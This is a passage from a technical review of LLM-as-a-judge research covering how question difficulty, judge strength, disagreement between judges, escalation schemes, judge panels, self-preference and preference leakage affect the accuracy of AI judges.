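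The gains were largest for generators that were fairly weak but not the weakest. These models wrote enough correct answers for the filter to keep, and their mistakes were still easy to spot. The strongest generators gained little because GPT-4o missed most of their errors.

A developer using GPT-4o as a judge could have it answer the questions instead. On the same 181 problems, the small Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its judge, while GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time. Using GPT-4o as a judge was about as accurate as asking it directly, but it was cheaper because GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to judge an answer and 482 to write one.

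### Hard questions and correct answers

On harder questions, judges accepted a smaller share of the correct answers (TPR), while the share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend. TPR probably fell because judges often compare the candidate answer with their own, which is more often wrong on hard questions.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, which has a probability of 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, as the judge, got 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

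Zhou and colleagues again used GPT-4.1-mini to check how common this was. On hard questions, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer. So the judge's own mistakes are an important cause of these rejections, but most of the rejections need another explanation.

On multiple-choice questions, this way of judging can do worse than guessing. Suppose a judge always gets the question wrong and accepts only candidates that match its own answer. It rejects every correct candidate, so its TPR is 0. If there are k options and wrong answers are spread evenly among them, a wrong candidate matches the judge's answer with probability 1/(k − 1), so

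TNR = (k − 2)/(k − 1).

With three options, the judge's true negative rate is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options, its balanced accuracy rises to 0.44. Some of the hard logic questions had only three options, and the judges scored below 0.5 on the hardest logic questions.

A developer can't calculate pass rates without an answer key, but can estimate difficulty from how much a model disagrees with itself. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer each question eight times. If p_j is the share of answers giving result j, their estimate is

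difficulty = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 8,

which is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they all differ. They repeated their analyses of question difficulty with this estimate and found the same patterns.

### When a stronger judge helps

On average across all questions, the models that solved more problems were also better judges, as in the earlier tests. But their advantage depended on how hard the questions were.

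On maths problems that the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time, the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65. In part of that range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged answers about equally well, each with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.

On medium-difficulty problems, where the average pass rate was 40% to 50%, judging accuracy rose steadily but fairly gently with solving ability (the correlation was above 0.9). Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, compared with about 0.7 for a model that solved about 50%.

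Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their judging accuracy on them differed by about 0.1. Some of that difference may come from how well they detect subtle mistakes in a convincing solution, which a model can miss even when it can solve the problem.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest questions and when the generator was strong. Neither judge was much use in these cases, and filtering with either one raised accuracy by about 10 points at most. Easy questions left few errors to remove, neither judge could handle the hardest questions, and both missed most of the strong generators' mistakes.

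The team suggests comparing two judges on a small set of questions with an answer key and using the cheaper one if their balanced accuracies are close. It would also make sense to compare both with using no judge. If neither improves much on the unfiltered answers, the money is probably better spent on a reference answer, a test program or a better generator.

### Have newer models changed this?

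These 15 models are now old, and most of the experiments used them without extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Both still had a lower TPR on hard questions and a lower TNR on answers from strong generators, though the fall in TNR was milder. Unlike the non-reasoning judges, they also had a higher TNR on easier questions. On maths questions, the main effects of difficulty and generator strength also held for the larger Qwen3-235B, and for Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one of which included an instruction to solve the problem first.

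Pandit and colleagues collected olympiad proofs from three stronger generators. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three judges found its mistakes the easiest to catch. But two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found Gemini's mistakes the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct proofs. A model's strength is a useful guide to how hard its mistakes are to catch, but the two rankings don't match exactly.

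Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4. Three inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, served as judges. On all five benchmarks, explanations from more accurate generators tended to be less helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because judges were worse at catching those generators' wrong answers. Judges did about equally well on right answers from strong and weak generators.

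The same team also followed Tulu 3.1 8B through its training, looking at wrong answers to school maths problems that judges had accepted when they saw only the final answer. One training stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When judges also saw the model's explanations, they rejected 72% of these wrong answers from the model before DPO and 60% from the model after it. A model can therefore become harder to check without becoming larger, perhaps because this kind of training makes all its explanations sound better, including the wrong ones.

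Comparing several answers to the same question can help expose these errors. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare a maths solution with alternative solutions and rewrite it to point out where they disagreed. Judges then got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, by 0.02 to 0.08 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The method didn't work consistently on factual questions, where the judges needed a stronger model to check each claim.

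Outside question answering, *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can spot fake academic references. Three judges caught 66% to 73% of the fakes that GPT-5.1 wrote, but at least 92% of those made with adversarial methods. This suggests that a capable model's ordinary errors can be harder to spot than fakes designed to fool the judge, although the comparison doesn't include fakes by a weaker model.

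Comparisons between small and large generators can also mislead. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with two much stronger ones, but warns against attributing differences in their results to capability, because the sets of answers and parts of the procedure also differed. It adds that its results are not evidence about the best generators available at the time.

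More recently, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the link between solving and judging in *AdvancedMathBench*. They had 11 models judge 888 university-level proofs that experts had graded. The last column below applies the earlier formula to their figures, assuming that half the proofs are valid.

| Judge | Score for writing undergraduate proofs | TPR | TNR | Valid among accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
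| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best at writing proofs, but it accepted most of the invalid ones. On a smaller set of doctoral-level problems, where judges also had to give sound reasons for their verdicts, models that wrote better proofs generally had a higher TNR (a rank correlation of 0.78) but a lower TPR (−0.49). Proof-writing ability was therefore only weakly related to overall judging accuracy (0.21). GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about details such as routine omissions and notation. GPT-4o, by contrast, rejected a correct answer because it had miscalculated its own.

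The absolute figures would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose to keep proofs on which another judge had given inconsistent verdicts.

A verifier's main weakness can also be rejecting valid solutions, rather than a low TNR. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed its task. These programs rejected 79% to 96% of the failures but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid solutions. A program that checks for one particular way of doing a task will reject other valid ways, however good the model that wrote it.

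None of these later studies repeats the full test with the best models of 2026 as both generators and judges. The evidence that strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch now covers several newer models. Zhou and colleagues' experiments are still the main evidence that hard questions lower the TPR and that a much stronger judge adds little on the hardest questions. Current models can solve many problems that were hard for those 15 models, so the point at which a stronger judge stops helping has probably moved to harder questions.

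## When a weak judge and a strong judge disagree, which is right?

When the two disagree, the stronger judge is usually right, but less often than it is across all cases. In some kinds of disagreement, the weaker judge is more likely to be right.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a strong judge assesses 90% of answers correctly and a weak judge 75%. Suppose also that each can only accept or reject an answer, and that their errors are independent. Only the strong judge is right on 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of answers, and only the weak judge is right on 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. They therefore disagree on 30% of answers, and the strong judge is right in 75% of those cases.

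Real judges are often wrong on the same answers. If both are wrong on a fraction c of the answers, only the strong judge is right on 0.25 − c of them, and only the weak judge is right on 0.10 − c. The table shows three possibilities.

| Answers both judges get wrong | Answers they disagree on | Strong judge right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (independent errors) | 30% | 75% | 96% |
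| 5% (some shared errors) | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| 10% (all the strong judge's errors are shared) | 15% | 100% | 88% |

In the last row, the strong judge is right whenever the weak judge is, so it is right every time they disagree and asking the weak judge adds nothing. Their agreement is no reason for more confidence either, because a shared verdict is slightly less likely to be right than the strong judge's average verdict.

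In every row, the strong judge alone is right on 15 percentage points more of the answers than the weak judge alone, which is simply the gap in their accuracy. If their accuracies are s and w, and they disagree on a share d of the answers, the strong judge is right in

½ + (s − w)/(2d)

of the disagreements. A developer can estimate s and w from a small set of answers with reference labels, and can count d without any labels.

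A larger model doesn't always have the higher accuracy that this formula requires. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges of different sizes on pairs of answers. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge was right 67.8% of the time and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge 46.3%. The larger judge must therefore be right in at least 62% of their disagreements, however their errors overlap. On PandaLM, a set covering a broad range of topics, the larger judge scored 76.9% and the smaller one 77.9%, so knowing which judge is larger doesn't help settle a disagreement.

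### Which judge accepted the answer?

The formula treats all errors alike, but weak judges often err on the side of acceptance. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models mark short answers to trivia questions against reference answers. They described each judge by P_c, the probability that it gives the correct verdict, and P₊, the probability that it accepts the answer in the remaining cases. P₊ was well above 0.5 for most judges, and they concluded that small models lean towards acceptance more than large ones when in doubt. Exceptions included Llama 3 70B, one of the best judges, with a P₊ of 0.90, and JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained to judge, with a P₊ of only 0.19.

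The two numbers imply a TPR and a TNR:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊ and TNR = 1 − (1 − P_c)P₊

GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B both accept 96% of correct answers, but GPT-4 rejects 91% of wrong answers and Mistral 7B rejects 74%.

The next table uses these rates to calculate how often GPT-4 would be right when the two disagree, assuming independent errors.

| | 50% of answers are correct | 90% of answers are correct |
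|---|---|---|
| Mistral accepts, GPT-4 rejects | 86% | 41% |
| Mistral rejects, GPT-4 accepts | 36% | 84% |

When half the answers are wrong, the judge that rejects an answer is usually right, even if it is Mistral, the weaker judge, because Mistral seldom rejects a correct answer. When 90% of the answers are correct, the judge that accepts is usually right. Mistral probably tends to miss the same wrong answers as GPT-4, and if so, its rejections are less reliable than this when GPT-4 accepts.

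More recent judges have shown the same leaning on a harder task. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found about 7.6% of them invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (TPR) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (TNR).

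Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (TNR 53.5%) but also wrongly rejected the largest share of valid feedback (TPR 83.8%). At those rates, it would correctly reject about 240 pieces of invalid feedback and wrongly reject about 890 valid ones. Roughly four in five of its rejections would be mistakes, because so little of the feedback was invalid. A developer who always sided with it over the more lenient judges would discard a lot of good feedback.

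### Letting a minority of judges veto an answer

If most judges accept too readily, a few rejections may be more informative than a majority of acceptances. Jain and colleagues tested a minority veto, which marks feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto correctly rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback (TNR), compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback (TPR).

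The goal was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. With malformed verdicts repaired, the veto's largest error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. The veto was also much more robust to missing verdicts; before the repairs, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points.

A veto can estimate the average well even when it gets many individual verdicts wrong. At the rates above, it would accept about 310 invalid pieces of feedback and reject about 250 valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel in the total, but a student would still see more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. The threshold of four came from the human labels, so a developer with a different task or set of judges would need labelled examples to choose a new one.

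About 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it, even one that let any single judge reject feedback.

### What changes when a developer replaces the judge?

Without reference labels, a developer who replaces a judge can see that the results have changed, but not whether they have improved. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about a person using photos, voice clips and text. GPT-5.4-mini judges the answers to 391 questions. The other 359 are about people missing from the material, and a keyword search checks whether the tested model declined to answer.

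Oh and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of 11 models' answers. The two judges agreed on between 80.6% and 92.1% of each model's answers, and Sol gave most of the models lower scores. The correlation between the judges' rankings of the models was only 0.66 for recall, the share of answerable questions a model got right, but 0.91 for calibrated accuracy, which covers all 750 questions. Both judges ranked the same model first.

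The higher correlation makes the judges look more interchangeable than they are. If R is a model's recall and U is the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer, then

calibrated accuracy = (391R + 359U)/750.

Nearly half of this score comes from the keyword search, which stays the same whichever judge is used, so the 0.66 is a better guide to what happens when the judge decides everything. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar effect, with correlations of 0.63 for recall and 0.89 for calibrated accuracy.

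Strong judges can also disagree widely. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models checked answers against the same assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the assertions, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%, so Claude and Gemini disagreed on at least 21.8% of them. The benchmark takes a majority vote, which makes its results less dependent on any one judge. But when one judge is lenient, one strict and one in between, the majority will tend to match the one in between, whose standard isn't necessarily right.

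### When people disagree too

Some answers, unlike those discussed so far, have no single correct verdict. People can reasonably disagree about whether a code summary is concise, for example. Researchers usually combine their scores into one label, such as the median. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software engineering benchmarks in which three to nine people had rated each item. In one, six people rated how well commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change, explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score in only 21% of cases.

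Pooled labels can make a judge look better than people for two reasons. The first is that the median reduces the effect of individual quirks. Suppose three people score a message 2, 3 and 4. A judge that gives it 3 matches the median exactly, even though no two people agree. The judge therefore has an easier target when it is compared with the median while people are compared with one another. A fairer method compares each person with the median of the other raters.

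He and colleagues did this for the half of the commit messages whose explanations people disagreed about most. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63 and each person's agreement with the median of the others was 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 would look much better than a person if its 0.63 were compared instead with people's agreement with one another, which was 0.40.

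The second reason is that researchers choose contested items because the human raters disagreed on them. This selection guarantees low human agreement, but the judge's ratings play no part in it. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put one of three human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to pick out the contested code summaries. That rater then appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. A judge that appears superhuman on contested items may therefore be no better than another human rater.

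Over all items on each of the three benchmarks, human raters agreed with one another more than the original studies' best AI judges agreed with them, although the gap on code readability wasn't statistically significant. Newer judges didn't reliably close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older judge in at most four of nine comparisons. On how well commit messages explained a change, the older GPT-4 scored 0.75 and the three newer models scored between 0.60 and 0.64. The newer models may have been at a disadvantage because they used the prompts published with the older judges. Still, as on MT-Bench, greater general ability didn't bring them much closer to human opinion.

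If a weak judge and a strong judge disagree about an item of this kind, both scores may fall within the range of scores people gave. In that case, reporting the range makes more sense than trying to decide which judge is right.

### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger judge

Some systems save money by calling the strong judge only when a cheap judge has low confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes a method that starts with a cheap model such as Mistral 7B. The method passes low-confidence comparisons to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and gives no verdict if GPT-4's confidence is also low.

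This only works if the system can detect when a judge is unsure, and judges tend to be overconfident. On one set of comparisons, the probability GPT-4 assigned to its own verdict was off by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues cut the error to under 10 points by prompting the judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaging the probabilities. They then used a small set of human-labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold for each judge, so that verdicts above it would very probably reach a chosen level of agreement with people.

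On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the system reached its target of 80% agreement with people, which GPT-4 alone almost never did. It gave a verdict on 79.1% of the comparisons, and the two cheaper models supplied 88.1% of those verdicts. The savings were smaller on a set of summaries with a 90% target, where the system judged only 55.7% of the comparisons and GPT-4 supplied 43.5% of the verdicts.

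Part of the improvement comes from leaving the hardest comparisons unjudged, which is reasonable if a person can review them but doesn't help a pipeline that needs a verdict every time. The agreement target is also an average, so at 80%, up to one verdict in five contradicts the human majority. If the weak judge was confident in such a verdict, the comparison is never passed to a stronger judge.

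Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out which answers are worth sending on. Suppose the cheap judge's score w is the true probability that an answer is correct. Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost a, and rejecting a correct answer cost b. Accepting the answer then has an expected cost of a(1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected cost of bw. The strong check is worth paying for only if both are greater than 1, which means

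1/b < w < 1 − 1/a.

If a is 10 and b is 4, the system should reject answers that score below 0.25, accept those above 0.90, and send the rest to the strong check. The savings are largest when the cheap judge often gives accurate scores near 0 or 1.

Kiyani and colleagues tested this approach on small sudoku puzzles and maths problems, adjusting the thresholds as results came in. Checking every sudoku move with the strong judge solved 44.2% of the puzzles. Their method solved 43.1% with 46% fewer checks by the strong judge, while using the weak judge alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak judge was less decisive, the method used about 2 checks by the strong judge per problem instead of 2.8, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

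The strong verifier had the answer key in both experiments. For sudoku it was a program, and for maths it was GPT-4o comparing each final answer with the correct one. The results therefore show how to use a nearly infallible check sparingly. A stronger judge without an answer key would misjudge some of the answers it received, so using it just as sparingly might reduce accuracy more.

The method also sends a small random share of the weak judge's confident verdicts to the strong judge. Without these audits, the system could not detect wrong answers that the weak judge confidently accepts. The audits let the system correct its thresholds and keep the overall error rate near its target, but most of these wrong answers are still accepted.

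### Panels of smaller judges

A majority vote of several weak judges can also replace a strong judge. If each weak judge is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time with three judges, just under 90% with five, and 93% with seven. A panel therefore needs seven weak judges to beat one strong judge that is right 90% of the time, and it saves money only if each costs less than a seventh as much as the strong judge.

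Shared errors make panels much less useful. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation ρ between errors when one judge votes several times on the same question. It was between 0.66 and 0.71 for several MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3. To predict the result of a vote, they gave each question its own probability that the judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters

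α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1),

where p is the judge's average accuracy. With p at 75% and ρ at 0.7, five votes are right 75.6% of the time, hardly better than one. Their predictions were never off by as much as two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine.

Using different models helps, though Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges. In its tests on sentiment and toxicity, panels of different models had less bias if their members also used different settings, such as prompts and rating scales.

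He and colleagues tested two more elaborate methods, both built on GPT-5.4-mini. CodeVisionary has several agents negotiate a score, and SE-Jury combines several judging strategies. On code readability, CodeVisionary scored 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, while the three frontier models scored between 0.17 and 0.19. On how well commit messages explained a change, CodeVisionary scored 0.37 and SE-Jury −0.04, both far behind the frontier models. A group of cheap judges can beat a strong one on some tasks, but developers have to test the group on their own task.

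Having a weak and a strong judge debate seems to help mainly by persuading the weak judge to agree with the strong one. Qwen3 4B alone was right on 61.7% of the LLMBar pairs, and after debating with the stronger GLM-5.1, the two reached 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate was no better than using only the stronger judge. Yang and colleagues also warn that they can't be sure the debate itself changed the verdicts, because their program filled in a default verdict when it couldn't read a judge's reply and didn't record how often it did so.

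Panels and escalation policies have trouble with errors that every judge makes. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, one question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, leaving out Lady Jane Grey. "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as wrong because it didn't give the last three their full titles. GPT-4 rejected only 34% of such incomplete answers and Llama 3 70B only 23%, so at least 43% must have been accepted by both judges. A system that escalated only when these two disagreed would miss all of those errors.

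*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one is meant to be grammatical and the other ungrammatical. By human judgment, 5.5% of the pairs are faulty. A panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the pairs and caught only 11% of the faulty ones. When asked to choose the better sentence, the models almost always chose the intended one, including where people thought it was wrong. None of the seven automatic checks, including the panel, was worth more than one human judge.

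When one judge disagrees with all the others, it is hard to tell who is right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) had five judges score an AI coach's feedback to dental hygiene students. One judge flagged some claims as made up, and none of the others did. A majority vote would ignore these flags, while a rule that lets any single judge veto would uphold them. No dental expert has graded the feedback, so the lone judge may have been mistaken or may have been the only one to notice a real problem.

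A person who settled every disagreement would resolve cases like this one, but would not catch the errors that all the judges share. With the two judges in the first example, between 2.5% and 10% of all answers would still get a wrong verdict. A developer can estimate the true figure by having a person check a random sample of the answers the judges agree on.

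## Does a judge favour models that resemble it or learned from it?

Judges tend to favour their own answers and those of models trained on their output. They also accept mistakes that they would make themselves, whichever model wrote the answer. A judge from another model family, usually one from another developer, avoids most of the favouritism but will still make many of the same mistakes as the models it judges.

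### Telling bias from a correct preference

Suppose the judge in the coat example had written its own candidate, which gave the price as £80, and then ranked it first. This could be self-preference, where a judge rates its own answer higher than its quality warrants. If a smaller model trained on the judge's output had written the answer, the judge might have favoured its familiar style, which is called preference leakage. The cause could also be an error that the judge and the generator share. If both treat the two percentage changes as cancelling out, the judge would accept £80 whichever model wrote it.

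A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right, so researchers need a comparison. An answer key shows whether the answer was correct, and other judges' rankings show whether this judge ranked it unusually high. To test whether authorship matters, researchers can replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and see if the judge votes for the replacement too. They can measure shared errors without a judge by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer.

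Self-preference matters only when the judge's own answers are among the candidates, for example when a developer adds the strong model's answer to a pool of weaker ones. Preference leakage and shared errors can distort the judge's verdicts on weaker models even when none of the candidate answers are its own.

### Judges grading their own answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered competition maths, exam subjects and programming, and all had an answer key or tests. The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82).

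Most of this preference was justified. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% on exam questions. Stronger models were more likely to make this mistake, though the trend was less clear on programming than on maths and exam questions, where it was clear.

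The two results are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a weaker model's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The judge's answer is right on 96 questions, and it chooses that answer every time. On the other four its answer is wrong, but it still chooses it on three. Then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it rejects the weaker model's answer on three of the four questions where that answer is right. A developer who adds weaker models' answers to correct the judge's mistakes will gain little from them.

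These votes may not be due to authorship, though. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, including Chen and colleagues', with an added control. Where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the earlier methods had measured.

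The average includes many small models, and more of the bias remained in some of the larger models. The table shows the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on exam questions.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
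| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Nearly a third of the largest model's apparent self-preference remained after the control, although that estimate is based on only 50 questions. Results for other models and tasks varied a lot. Llama 3.3 70B showed an excess self-preference of 23.3 points on exam questions and −3.8 on maths. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's.

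In this control, the replacement may contain a different mistake, which gives a judge that treats its own wrong answer as correct a reason to reject the replacement regardless of its source. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar though less precise results. The remaining bias is probably related to how the answer is written or argued.

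Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often if they were models trained to reason at length. With the added control, step-by-step reasoning by ordinary models had mixed effects and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. Reasoning may mainly help by making the judge more accurate about all answers, including its own.

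Recent models still show the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author.

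Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt did not remove this bias, and showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

The 1.22 figure slightly overstates the bias because the other seven judges also rank their own answers too high. A judge that moves its own answer up by b places moves the other seven down by b/7 places on average. The measured difference is therefore b + b/7, which makes b about 1.07 places. There was also no answer key, so part of the bias may come from a judge agreeing with the medical opinion behind its own answer.

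### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a stronger one, then use the stronger model to judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates the small model's scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, to avoid influence from other models' answers. The three large models then judged pairs of these "students" on two sets of open-ended questions.

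Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. For each student, the researchers calculated how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average under the two teachers:

excess = (W(i, i) − A)/A, where A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j))/2.

The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

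That was the score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. For the Qwen students of the same teachers, it was 27.9%. With Llama and Gemini as teachers, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, but with GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). A score near zero shows that the two judges give similar verdicts. If they do so because they like the same style, both could still be favouring a student for its style.

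The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using the Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training answers? | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given different prompts | 22.3% |
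| A close relative of the judge (e.g. GPT-4o, judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (e.g. GPT-4o, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

A student can thus pick up the judge's preferences without seeing the judge's answers, as long as its teacher learned from those answers. Belonging to the same family had a much smaller effect. Family bias also appears in judges of images and text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Qwen-based models favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings.

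The judges favoured their own students even though, when Li and colleagues asked them to recognise those students' answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students wrote 82.4% of the answers, so the answers contained traces of the teacher. The researchers then had another model rewrite the answers to remove some of these traces while keeping the meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format reduced it to 9.8%. Changing only the wording had less effect.

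Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming. It was highest in the smallest students, perhaps because they learn a teacher's style more easily than its skill. This is a problem for anyone using a strong judge to check small models. When students were trained on a mixture of sources, leakage fell roughly in proportion to the teacher's share of the answers, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

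The leakage score also depended on how the student was trained. It was only 5.2% with DPO, where the large models chose between the student's own answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. But DPO earlier made Tulu's wrong answers harder to reject, so a lower leakage score doesn't mean that the student's mistakes are easy to catch.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. In a second set, from 349 models, the average was 42%,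 compared with 13% for random picking.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy in a different way. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they should agree with probability

p_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the probability that both models are right plus the probability that they make the same mistake. Similarity is calculated as in Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions should agree on 52% of them by chance. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different options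 count as fairly similar.

Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this when they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. In the set of 71 models, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

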